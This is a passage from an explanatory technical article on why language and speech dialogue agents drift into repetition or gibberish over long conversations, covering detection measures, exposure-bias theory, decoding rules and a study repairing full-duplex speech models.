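The last test is the hardest, because the replacement is a human sentence on the right topic that comes one turn too early. The researchers averaged each classifier's distance from the correct result over the four tests. The classifier they used for their main results had an average error of 0.193, and the best one they tried had 0.152.

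A coin flip would have an average error of only 0.25, because it gets the first two tests right and misses the other two by 50 points each. The classifier behind the 37% figure was therefore closer to a coin flip than to a perfect judge. Since it caught 95% of the likeliest-token replies, it had probably learned how such replies are worded, but not much about whether a reply fits the conversation.

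### Human judges and language-model judges

Researchers often check other measures against human judgments, but human accuracy varies widely. In the study by Ippolito and colleagues, untrained workers on Mechanical Turk did no better than chance. University students who first went through ten examples as a group reached 71.4% accuracy on the longest texts, and the best of them exceeded 85%. Even so, two randomly chosen raters agreed on only 59% of the texts.

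Experience with ChatGPT seems to help people recognize AI-generated text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) collected 1,790 judgements on 300 articles, some of which had been paraphrased or otherwise altered to hide their origin. Regular users were good at the task. A finding that people couldn't recognize AI-generated text therefore depends on which people were tested.

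Even good judges can miss a loss of variety because they usually see one reply at a time, so an agent that gives everyone the same sensible answer looks as human to them as one that varies its answers. Hashimoto and colleagues showed this with a chatbot trained on 37.3 million Reddit exchanges. They asked 20 people to rate how typical each reply was, then combined the ratings with the probabilities the chatbot assigned to the replies to estimate how much variety it had lost.

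On their scales, 1 means no detectable difference from people. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the score based only on human ratings from 0.56 to 0.92, but reduced the variety score from 1.00 to 0.57. The combined score fell from 0.56 to 0.49, so the chatbot became easier to distinguish from people even though its individual replies looked much better. The samples were small (100 human and 100 machine replies per setting), but the fall in variety is large.

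Researchers now often check for drift with a language model, which is cheap enough to run on every conversation. Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read one-minute stretches of transcript and label each as gibberish or not. They then compared the labels with the judgments of eight listeners, who heard the audio of 40 stretches without seeing the labels or transcripts. Gemini had labelled half of these stretches gibberish.

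Gemini's labels matched the majority of listeners on 36 of the 40 clips. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.80, similar to the average of 0.76 between pairs of listeners. Most listeners agreed with all 20 of Gemini's gibberish labels. The four disagreements were clips that Gemini labelled readable and most listeners judged to be gibberish. Gemini read text while the listeners heard audio, which may explain some of these disagreements.

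Kim and colleagues conclude that the true amount of gibberish may be slightly higher than they report. The undercount could be more serious for an agent that rarely breaks down. Gemini missed gibberish in four of the 20 clips it passed. If that rate held for an agent with only 10% of its clips labelled gibberish, Gemini would have missed gibberish in another 18%. People should therefore check a good number of the clips such a judge passes, as well as the ones it flags.

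The wording of the instructions also affects which faults a label catches. Kim and colleagues told Gemini not to count repetition as gibberish if the words were understandable, and to ignore whether the reply was relevant. They measured repetition by counting, and scored relevance with a separate prompt that included the other speaker's words. A tester who used only the gibberish label would miss understandable repetition and irrelevant replies.

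### Three replies on which the measures disagree

Suppose a tester asks three players in the bargaining game what they want:

- A looping agent answers "i want the ball i want the ball i want the ball".
- A second agent has trained with a partner until the two use "hats" to mean books and "books" to mean hats. It answers "i want the hats and you can have the books".
- A person types "gimme both hats n ur welcome to the rest".

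Measuring diversity requires more than one reply, so suppose each player also sends a message in a second game. The looping agent and the person each resend their first message, while the second agent sends a new one that repeats no word pairs. The repetition and diversity scores in the table are calculated from the words in these messages, and the other entries are invented for illustration.

| | Looping agent | Agent with a private code | Person |
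|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under a model of human text | 2.3 | 8 | 60 |
| Repeated four-word sequences | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Different word pairs over two games | 18% | 100% | 50% |
| Classifier's probability that the player is human | 2% | 85% | 90% |
| Judges who think the player is human | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Language-model judge's label | readable | readable | readable |
| Training partner understands the offer | yes | yes | no partner |
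| Another person understands the offer | yes | no | yes |

The loop has the lowest perplexity because only its first four words are hard to predict. If those words have a perplexity of 8 and each repeated word has a probability of 0.8, the whole reply has a perplexity of 2.3. The person's slang has the highest perplexity, and some judges mistake it for a machine's writing. The person also scores lower on diversity than the agent with the private code, but two messages are too few for that difference to mean much.

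The agent with the private code does well on every measure except the last. When another person takes "hats" literally, that person and the agent enter different deals and both score zero. The looping agent would pass that test, however, because anyone can understand that it is asking for the ball.

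## How an imitator's errors can grow as it reads its own words

An agent can predict human transcripts well and still write badly on its own. One proposed cause is exposure bias, the mismatch between training on human text and generating from the model's own text. If the agent in the bargaining game happens to write "i want the the", its training has barely shaped the probabilities for what follows, so another odd word becomes more likely. That word would make the context even less like the human transcripts, and further errors more likely.

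The model might not make that second slip. It could continue with "hats and you can have the rest", and after a few more ordinary words the first slip would hardly matter. Researchers disagree about whether such errors build up or fade.

### Why imitation training is behaviour cloning

Engineers met this problem earlier in machines that copy human drivers. A program trained on recordings of good driving learns what to do in the middle of the lane. If it steers slightly wide, its camera shows a view that the recordings rarely contain, and its next correction may be worse.

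The driving program is an example of behaviour cloning, which covers only the situations the expert met. To show that imitation training is the same thing with people as the expert, Arora and colleagues measure the model's loss in a context $s$ as the divergence between what people would write next and what the model predicts:

$$\ell(s) = \sum_w P(w \mid s)\, \ln \frac{P(w \mid s)}{\pi(w \mid s)}$$

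Here $P$ gives the human probabilities and $\pi$ gives the model's. On average, this loss differs from the log loss of imitation training only by the entropy of the human replies, which training cannot change. Minimising either loss therefore leads to the same model.

The same loss can also measure what happens in use. Let $T$ be the number of tokens. The average error per token in training conditions, $\epsilon$, uses contexts that people wrote, and the regret uses contexts that the model wrote:

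$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim P}\left[\ell(s_t)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\left[\ell(s_t)\right]$$

Regret is normally the learner's loss minus the expert's, but the expert's loss is zero here. Arora and colleagues then borrow a bound from Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell's work on imitation learning:

$$T\epsilon \;\le\; \text{regret} \;\le\; T^2\epsilon$$

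The regret equals $T\epsilon$ when the model does as well on its own contexts as on human ones, because each token then adds $\epsilon$ on average. It reaches $T^2\epsilon$ when all the risk of error is in the first token and a mistake there makes every later token wrong.

Neither end of the range holds strictly for language models. A model could do better than $T\epsilon$ if its own words lead to contexts that it predicts unusually well. The upper end was derived for problems in which the loss at each step is at most 1, but log loss is unbounded. The bound is most useful as a guide to how errors might grow.

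### A toy case

Counting errors makes the difference concrete. Suppose that as long as a model is in familiar contexts, each token has a 0.001 chance of taking it out of them, and that every token it writes outside them is an error. If the model recovers at once, 100 tokens bring about 0.1 expected errors. If it never recovers, the chance that token $t$ is an error is the chance that the model has left by then, and the expected total is

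$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.999^{t}\right) \approx 4.9$$

The bound allows up to 10 wrong tokens on average. With the same average risk per token, the model could reach 10 only if all the risk fell on the first token, which would then have a 10% chance of ruining all 100. When the risk is spread evenly, a model that leaves familiar contexts does so halfway through on average, so the expected number of wrong tokens is at most about 5.

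The table adds a case between the extremes, in which a model outside familiar contexts has a one-in-ten chance of returning at each token.

| Tokens | Expected errors, recovering at once | Expected errors, one-in-ten chance of recovering | Expected errors, never recovering | Chance of no error at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 90% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 18.8 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 368 | 37% |

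Doubling the length from 100 to 200 tokens doubles the errors of the model that recovers at once and nearly quadruples those of the model that never recovers. The model with a one-in-ten chance of recovering makes more errors than the first, but its error rate soon levels off at about 1% of tokens. Dongre and colleagues saw a similar levelling off in their eight-turn conversations.

### Does accuracy have to decay exponentially?

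A popular argument holds that long outputs from such models are bound to go wrong. If each token has an independent chance $e$ of being wrong, the chance that all $n$ tokens are right is $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially with $n$. At a 1% error rate, 37% of 100-token outputs would be error-free. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to a 2023 post by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

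The last column of the toy table shows this formula's values for $e = 0.001$, which are the same for all three models. At 1,000 tokens, each model has a 37% chance of a flawless output, although one gets 0.1% of its tokens wrong on average and another gets 37% wrong. The formula doesn't distinguish between a reply with one odd word and a reply that collapses. The chance of a flawless output is the right measure for a long calculation in which any wrong digit ruins the answer, but an error usually does less harm in conversation.

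Arbuzov and colleagues object to the formula itself, on the grounds that tokens don't matter equally. They divide them into $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and changes of topic, and $n-k$ others that become easy to predict as context accumulates:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest are always right, the chance of success is 40%, compared with about 1 in 23,000 if all 1,000 were equally risky. But limiting errors to key tokens doesn't by itself remove the exponential decay. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stays constant, 10,000 tokens contain 900 key ones, and the chance of success falls to about 1 in 8,500.

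The decay slows only if key tokens become a smaller share of longer texts. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but an error at one step can make later errors more or less likely. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks in which every step had one right answer. Accuracy fell faster than exponentially once the output passed a certain length, because earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones.

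*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests a possible mechanism. It found that models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately and confidently when the earlier digits in the context were correct. Its explanation is that a model may continue a wrong answer as if the context called for wrong answers. That would make sense for an imitator, since a text with one mistake often has others. Part of what looks like accumulating error could then be accurate imitation of careless writing. The regret defined above wouldn't count this part, because it compares the model with what people would write after the same text.

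*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how such dependence could work. Each earlier error adds a little to the chance of failure at the current step. If $\bar q$ is the failure rate with a clean context and $c$ the strength of the effect, the rate at step $t$ is approximately

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar q = 0.001$ and an invented $c$ of 0.05, the failure rate reaches 12.5% by the hundredth token, and the expected number of errors over 100 tokens is 2.6. The formula is meant only to give intuition. Its values aren't fitted to any model, and it is invalid once the predicted probabilities exceed 1. In the toy case a model can recover at every token, whereas here the effect of an error never wears off. A small difference in how long errors linger can therefore matter more than the error rate.

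### Measuring the effect

The obvious test is to give a model either human text or its own text and compare how well it continues each. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, using a network trained on Wikipedia articles. Each context began with a 20-word human prompt, followed by 20 to 60 more words from either the article or the model. The model then wrote another 20 words, which workers on Mechanical Turk rated from 0 to 5.

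| Words between prompt and continuation | Quality after human text | Quality after the model's text | Consistency after human text | Consistency after the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

Continuing from its own text lowered the model's quality ratings by about 1% and its consistency ratings by about 3%. Neither gap grew steadily with length, although both should have if errors were building up. The 3% may overstate the effect, because raters judged whether a continuation fitted its context, and the model's contexts were worse to begin with.

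He and colleagues also wanted to compare the model's probabilities with the true ones, which nobody knows for human text. They therefore used one trained network as a stand-in for people and trained a smaller network on its output. The smaller network's predictions were between 1% and 3% further from the stand-in's when the context was its own text than when it was the stand-in's. Scrambling the word order of the contexts increased the error by almost 90%. The mismatch can therefore greatly increase error, but the model's own text differed far too little from the stand-in's to have that effect.

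The models also recovered from scrambled contexts. After a scrambled passage about an Australian air force officer, the Wikipedia model went on to write about who had replaced him in October 1942. In automatic scores, too, the harm from a scrambled context shrank as the model wrote more.

He and colleagues point out that a model that ignored its context would pass the test easily but write terribly. They also used short texts. Extra tests at 80 and 100 words gave similar results, but a slow build-up of errors might not show even at those lengths.

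In 2022, Arora and colleagues tested longer continuations. They took 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each from Wikitext-103, the same collection of Wikipedia articles, and had the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue them to a maximum length of 512 tokens. They used a version of GPT-2 trained further on Wikitext-103 as a substitute for human writers. For each length $l$, they divided the total regret up to that length by the average error per token on human contexts. If errors did not accumulate, the result would equal $l$.

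Dividing by the error on human contexts helps separate exposure bias from other causes of error growth. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that the errors of two GPT-2 models grew faster than sentence length even on test sentences supplied to them. The models weren't conditioning on their own output, so exposure bias can't explain this kind of growth.

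Arora and colleagues found that accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length, and the excess over $l$ grew almost linearly. The excess ranged from about 25% to 70%, depending on the decoding rule. At 512 tokens, the upper end of the bound would allow 512 times the minimum error, but the model made at most about 1.7 times the minimum. If the excess rose in a straight line to 70%, doubling the length from 256 to 512 tokens would multiply the accumulated error by about 2.5, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for purely quadratic growth.

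The same arithmetic partly reconciles the two studies. With ordinary random sampling, which He and colleagues used for their main tests, the excess was 39%. If it had grown linearly to that level over 512 tokens, it would have been only about 5% after 60. The studies measure different things, so their figures needn't match, but a small early gap is compatible with a larger one later.

One reason to be cautious about the later gap is that a GPT-2 model was used as a substitute for people. Its training data contained few repetitive or garbled contexts, so in those contexts it may predict what people would write no better than the model being tested does.

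The study also showed why perplexity doesn't detect the problem. Log perplexity is the average error per token on human contexts plus a constant, so it should track $\epsilon$ almost perfectly, and the correlation was 0.9997. Its correlation with regret per token was only 0.4003. In the toy case, the model that recovers at once and the one that never recovers could have identical perplexities, because they differ only in contexts that the perplexity test doesn't include.

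### When the model can represent the people it copies

Neither experiment explains why imitation training should leave a model vulnerable to errors in its own words. As He and colleagues note, a model that reached the lowest possible log loss would write exactly as people do, so its own words would never create an unfamiliar context. Exposure bias can matter only because training doesn't reach that minimum, and the theoretical question is how the effect of this shortfall depends on the length of the text.

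Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, answer it for the case in which some available setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Suppose training chooses from a finite set of $|\Pi|$ models the one with the lowest log loss on $n$ independent transcripts. If the set contains the expert's distribution $P$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chosen model $\hat\pi$ satisfies

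$$D_H^2(P, \hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}, \qquad D_H^2(P,\pi) = \sum_r \left(\sqrt{P(r)} - \sqrt{\pi(r)}\right)^2$$

The squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$ compares the probabilities of whole texts $r$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that have no texts in common. If someone scores each text from 0 to 1, the model's average score can't fall below the human average by more than $D_H$.

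The length $T$ doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidate models, 10,000 transcripts and $\delta = 0.01$, the average score falls short by at most 0.061, whether the transcripts have 10 tokens or 10,000. Real networks have infinitely many settings, but the theorem extends to them with a suitable measure of how varied the candidate models are.

This seems to contradict the older bound of $T^2\epsilon$. The two bounds are easiest to reconcile when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Let $p$ be the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a text. Both write the same tokens up to the first departure, so $p$ is the same whether the model or the expert is writing. The model averages at most $Tp$ errors per text, even if every token after the first departure is wrong.

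The toy case kept the risk per token at 0.001 for every length, so $p$ rose from about 10% at 100 tokens to 63% at 1,000. The theorem implies that training on enough long transcripts keeps $p$ low, so the risk per token must fall as texts get longer.

People don't always say the same thing in the same situation, and the guarantee is weaker for such experts. If the total score of a text can't exceed $R$, the shortfall is at most about $R\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/n}$, ignoring constants and smaller factors. For a fixed $R$, this bound still doesn't depend on length, but halving it takes four times as many transcripts. If every token can earn a point, $R$ equals the length $T$, and the number of transcripts needed to keep the total shortfall fixed grows with $T^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even one that consults the expert during training.

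The guarantee also assumes that the model uses the same parameters at every position, as today's language models do. Separate parameters for each position would make $\ln|\Pi|$ grow with length. The guarantee covers only texts like those in the transcripts, so it doesn't extend to the hundredth turn of an agent trained on negotiations that average fewer than seven turns.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with runs of 50 to 500 steps. Length made little difference to the robot's score, and the game imitator did slightly better on longer runs. The results were less favourable on a language task, in which a small transformer had to complete strings of brackets so that every opening bracket had a match in the right order, and a second transformer of the same design learned to imitate its output. With the number of examples fixed, the imitator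 did worse as the strings got longer.

Their explanation is that longer strings need a more complex expert, which is harder to learn. As evidence, they show that the combined size of the expert's weights grew with string length. Weight size is a rough measure of complexity, but the explanation is plausible. It would also apply to conversation, since a speaker has more to keep track of in a longer one.

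### When it can't

A finite network probably can't reproduce the distribution of everything people say. Under this misspecification, length matters again, and an example shows how. Suppose 99% of transcripts are ordinary and 1% are odd, perhaps because someone pasted in a block of computer code. Training has to choose between two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to ordinary transcripts | correct | half what it should be |
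| Probability given to odd transcripts | halved again at every token | correct |
| Share of output that no person would write | at most 1% | 49.5% |
| Extra log loss at 50 tokens | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Extra log loss at 200 tokens | 1.39 | 0.69 |

Model A is the better model, but its loss on the odd transcripts grows with every token. Beyond 99 tokens, imitation training selects Model B, which produces nonsense about half the time. At 200 tokens, Model A's squared Hellinger distance from human text is 0.02, while Model B's is 0.58, or 29 times as large.

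Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that this can happen in general. They construct cases in which the best model is within a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, while log-loss training picks one whose squared distance is at least proportional to $\varepsilon^2 T$, until it nears the maximum. They also prove a limit on the damage. Suppose the expert never gives a token more than $W$ times the probability that a candidate model gives it. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

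$$D_H^2(P,\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta) + \ln W\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n} \;+\; \frac{T \ln W}{\delta}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(P,\pi)$$

More transcripts shrink the first term but not the second, in which $T$ multiplies the distance between the expert and the best model in the model class. If the class contains the expert, that distance is zero and the dependence on length disappears, as Foster and colleagues found.

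Researchers call this effect "amplification", but the word can be misleading. Training on long transcripts has selected a worse model, Model B, rather than one that starts well and gets worse by reading its own text. The theorem concerns the quality of whole texts, so by itself it doesn't show that an agent will deteriorate during a conversation.

In principle, a training rule from statistics called the $\rho$-estimator avoids the problem. It compares each candidate model with every rival but limits how much any one transcript can count. In the example, each ordinary transcript counts 0.17 in Model A's favour and each odd one at most 1 against it. Ordinary transcripts are 99 times as common, so the rule picks Model A at every length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the rule keeps the squared distance to at most a constant multiple of the best possible, plus a term that shrinks with more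 data.

The difficulty is computation. Comparing two models is easy, but a network has a vast number of possible settings, and the rule requires a search for the setting that does best against its worst rival. Rohatgi and colleagues examine how far a cheaper method could go:

- Any method that fits the predictions for each position in turn can suffer a factor proportional to $T$, even with unlimited data. In the construction that proves this, however, the best model's squared distance is only $2^{-T}$, so multiplying it by $T$ does no visible harm. The construction also gives every position its own parameters.
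- Better methods face a limit even for simple models that score each token with a weighted sum of fixed features. No algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every power of $T$. The proof assumes that a standard problem in cryptography, recovering a hidden pattern from noisy sums of bits, is as hard as cryptographers believe. It leaves open a factor such as $\sqrt{T}$.
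- With a vocabulary of only two tokens, learning the text in chunks of $K$ tokens reduces the factor to about $T/K$. For 1,000 tokens, chunks of ten would reduce it from about 1,000 to 100, but the computing time rises steeply with the length of the chunks.

These are worst cases, so they don't show that any particular chatbot has these problems. But they make it unlikely that a small change to the training loss will remove the dependence on length for every possible model and kind of text.

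In a May 2026 follow-up, *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, Xu, Yuan and Zhan dispute what the dependence means. They measure the distance between whole-text distributions by KL divergence, which log-loss training reduces, instead of Hellinger distance. They also assume a limit on how far the model's probabilities can fall below the expert's. The chosen model's divergence is then at most a constant factor times that of the best available model, whatever the length, plus an error from limited data.

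The error from limited data does grow in proportion to $T$, and Xu and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Collecting more transcripts reduces this error, but no amount of data makes up for a model class that doesn't fit. They conclude that the factor of $T$ in the earlier work is an artefact of measuring by Hellinger distance.

In the example with two models, training does its job by picking the model with the lower KL divergence. At 200 tokens, that is Model B, with 0.69 compared to Model A's 1.39. But Model B writes nonsense half the time. Like Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift, KL divergence gives little weight to gibberish, but it heavily penalises a model that gives some rare human text almost no probability.

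Xu and colleagues also use their divergence to bound the loss in quality. For texts scored from 0 to 1, the average shortfall is at most the square root of half the divergence. This bound is 0.59 for Model B, which is close to the model's real shortfall if nonsense scores 0 and everything else scores 1. For Model A the bound is 0.83, although the model's real shortfall can't exceed 0.01.

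## Generating replies and sustaining long conversations

The theory of error growth mostly treats an agent as drawing each token at random from its model's probabilities. In practice, a decoding rule usually changes those probabilities first. The same model can produce a sensible reply under one rule and a loop or nonsense under another.

### From probabilities to words

Suppose an agent in the bargaining game has written "i want the", and its model gives "ball" a probability of 0.5, "hats" 0.3 and "books" 0.2. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, so the agent always asks for the ball.

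Beam search looks for a reply that is likely as a whole, while greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial replies at once, often five, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the five most probable results. For example, the next word might be "ball" with a probability of 0.5 or "hats" with a probability of 0.3. If the most likely word after "ball" has a probability of 0.4 and the most likely word after "hats" has 0.9, the two-word continuations have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.27. Beam search would rank the one starting with "hats" higher, but greedy decoding would miss it because it would already have chosen "ball".

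Temperature keeps the random draw but changes the odds. For a temperature $\tau$, the program replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, which Lewis and colleagues used for their negotiators, the exponent is 2. Squaring the three probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66 for "ball", 0.24 for "hats" and 0.11 for "books". The change is modest for one word but compounds, so over ten such choices the chance of taking the top word every time rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 66.

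A model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them are wrong at any given point. If the wrong ones have a combined probability of 2% at each step, a 50-token reply drawn at random has a 64% chance of containing at least one. Top-k sampling reduces this risk by keeping only a fixed number of the likeliest tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 0.8. This set can shrink to one token when that token has most of the probability, and grow to hundreds when the probability is spread across many tokens.

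A repetition penalty makes recently used tokens less likely by changing their logits, the raw scores from which a network calculates its probabilities. Each token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its logit, so logits of 2, 1.49 and 1.08 would give the three probabilities in the example. A common version of the penalty, introduced with the language model CTRL, divides positive logits by a number $\rho$ and multiplies negative ones by it. If "ball" has already occurred and $\rho$ is 1.2, its logit falls from 2 to 1.67 and its probability from 0.5 to 0.42.

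| Decoding rule | "ball" | "hats" | "books" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling at temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Repetition penalty of 1.2 on "ball" | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

A weakness of this penalty is that the same setting can have very different effects on two models that make identical predictions. For example, adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the penalty would then cut the logit of "ball" from 12 to 10, and its probability would fall to 0.12 instead of 0.42.

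### The same model under six rules

Arora and colleagues also compared how decoding rules affected GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia passages. The excess error in the table is their estimate of the error added by exposure bias.

| Decoding rule | Repeated four-word sequences | Excess error | Different tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.90 | 61% | 7,833 |
| Beam search with five candidates | 0.81 | 70% | 10,966 |
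| Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.94 | 0.22 | 49% | 22,582 |
| Random sampling at temperature 1 | 0.19 | 39% | 23,729 |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 0.17 | 35% | 26,251 |
| Random sampling at temperature 1.2 | 0.16 | 25% | 25,225 |
| Human text | 0.03 | | 28,739 |

Given a passage about a naval blockade in the American Civil War, greedy decoding produced "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans" and then repeated it until the excerpt ended. Beam search produced slightly more varied text but kept repeating the date 23 December and the words "but it was too late".

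Every row uses the same parameters, so the model's average error on human text is also the same. Arora and colleagues infer that better text is strongly linked to less accumulation of error. The link is real, but it is uncertain which causes which. The model predicts badly when its context contains a loop, so loops could be raising the error as much as error is causing loops. The worst decoding rule also depends on the measure, since beam search has more excess error than greedy decoding but repeats itself less.

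None of these measures detects nonsense, either. The researchers judged the text sampled at temperature 1.2 the most coherent, but in their example General Grant, who commanded the Union armies, is under arrest and held by the Union Army. Raising the temperature gives more weight to unlikely words, so it reduces repetition whether or not the text makes sense.

People often reuse single words. In the human text, 43% of tokens had already occurred within the previous 128 tokens, almost the same share as under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding differs in repeating whole phrases, which people rarely do. A penalty on every recently used word therefore also discourages repetition that ordinary writing needs.

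### Why repetition feeds itself

Each time a phrase appears in the context, the model tends to become more likely to produce it again. This may partly be good imitation of human text. When a person has written the same line three times in a row, the text may well be a song or a chant, so a fourth repetition is a reasonable guess.

The decoding rule then determines how hard the loop is to leave. As a simplification, each phrase can be treated as a single choice between repeating and moving on. If a phrase has recurred often enough that the model gives another repetition a probability of 0.9, random sampling continues the loop for nine more repetitions on average. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of repeating, raising them from 9:1 to 81:1, so the average becomes 81 more repetitions. Greedy decoding never leaves the loop unless the probability of repeating falls below 0.5.

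A low temperature can also make loops easier to enter. Suppose repetition has a probability of 0.3, and the other 0.7 is divided equally among ten different ways to continue. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of repeating rises to 65%, because each alternative has a probability of only 0.07. The same effect makes "I don't know" the most likely reply to a question with many good answers. If a single alternative had the whole 0.7, the lower temperature would reduce the chance of repeating to 16%.

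Random sampling makes loops shorter but doesn't rule them out. A long enough conversation gives a model many chances to fall into one.

### An hour of talking

A text-based dialogue model produces tokens only when it replies. The full-duplex speech models that Kim and colleagues tested in 2026 listen and speak at the same time, so they produce output for every frame of sound, even when they are silent. At 12.5 frames a second, an hour of conversation is 45,000 frames.

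Two of the five models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, use a sliding window. They keep the most recent 3,000 frames, or four minutes, and discard the oldest frame whenever a new one arrives. The other three, Raon-SpeechChat, BayLing-Duplex and Lychee-FD, keep everything until their context is full, which takes about 5 to 17.5 minutes.

The researchers took 40 long conversations from CANDOR, a collection of recordings of people talking to each other, and played one speaker's side to each model for up to an hour. Because a recording can't react to what a model says, they also ran 40 live sessions per model of up to 20 minutes, in which the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the partner's lines and a speech synthesiser read them aloud.

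PersonaPlex began one conversation by introducing itself as Alex from the Seattle area. After six minutes, it was repeating "you go back to your normal life". It fell silent after nine or ten minutes, then at 13 minutes produced "core offensive of the core the good blue of the event seven".

Every model either broke down or ran out of context. Over an hour of replay, the two sliding-window models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, produced gibberish in all 40 conversations. BayLing-Duplex did so in 90% of them before its context filled up, and Lychee-FD in 30%. These last two figures depend heavily on the definition, which counts a conversation if even one minute of it is gibberish. Requiring three consecutive minutes of gibberish would reduce BayLing-Duplex's count from 36 conversations to 3, because it often goes silent after the first minute of gibberish, and Lychee-FD's to zero. The counts for Moshi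 and PersonaPlex would not change.

### One missing entry

Kim and colleagues looked for causes in the two sliding-window models. For each frame, such a model stores intermediate results, called a key–value entry, in a cache and uses them when it processes later frames.

Moshi's published fine-tuning code cuts recordings into chunks and starts each chunk with an empty cache, so every training example includes an entry that the model computed with nothing before it. A live conversation also starts with an empty cache, but after four minutes the sliding window discards that first entry. From then on, the model uses a cache without such an entry, which it never did in training.

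If this causes the breakdown, a longer window should delay it. The researchers varied the window and found that the models began producing gibberish after about 2.7 window lengths and fell silent after about 1.6. When the models heard only silence, gibberish still scaled with the window, starting after about 2.5 window lengths, so the content of the conversation can't be the main cause. Repetition showed no clear relation to the window. A delay longer than one window is plausible because entries that the model computed while the first entry was still in the cache stay there for up to another full window.

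In a second experiment, the researchers kept one early entry in the cache and let the window slide over the rest as usual. They tried ten entries, including the second, third and fourth, and only the first prevented gibberish in every run. Keeping more opening entries along with it made no further difference, and keeping none led to gibberish every time.

This gap between training and use differs from the usual form of exposure bias, which concerns unfamiliar words in the context. Here the model's own words could be ordinary when the breakdown starts. An observer who saw only the transcript would probably attribute the gibberish, incorrectly, to small errors that had built up over ten minutes.

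Models also repeated themselves because their own recent words influenced what they said next. They most often repeated short, common words, such as "of", "then" and "yeah". In PersonaPlex, the word that came to dominate a loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop began. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the models' context. The more copies they inserted, the more often the models used the word in the next 20 seconds.

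### Repair without retraining

The repair kept the first cache entry permanently and applied a CTRL-style repetition penalty to any of the model's last 512 words. Neither required changing the models' parameters.

These models use special tokens for staying quiet, so an ordinary penalty on words would have made silence more likely. After applying the penalty, the researchers raised the logits of all words by an equal amount to keep the total probability of speaking the same. If the model still stayed silent for a long time while the user was also quiet, they gradually made the silence token less likely.

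| Replays of up to an hour | Repetition | Prolonged silence | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, unchanged | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Moshi, first entry kept | 10% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Moshi, first entry kept and words penalised | 0% | 7.5% | 0% |
| PersonaPlex, unchanged | 90% | 85% | 100% |
| PersonaPlex, first entry kept and words penalised | 2.5% | 47.5% | 0% |

Keeping the first entry reduced Moshi's repetition from 65% of conversations to 10%, and adding the penalty eliminated it. The penalty alone also stopped the repetition but did not reduce the gibberish. Most of the loops therefore seem to have required both the missing entry and the feedback from recent words.

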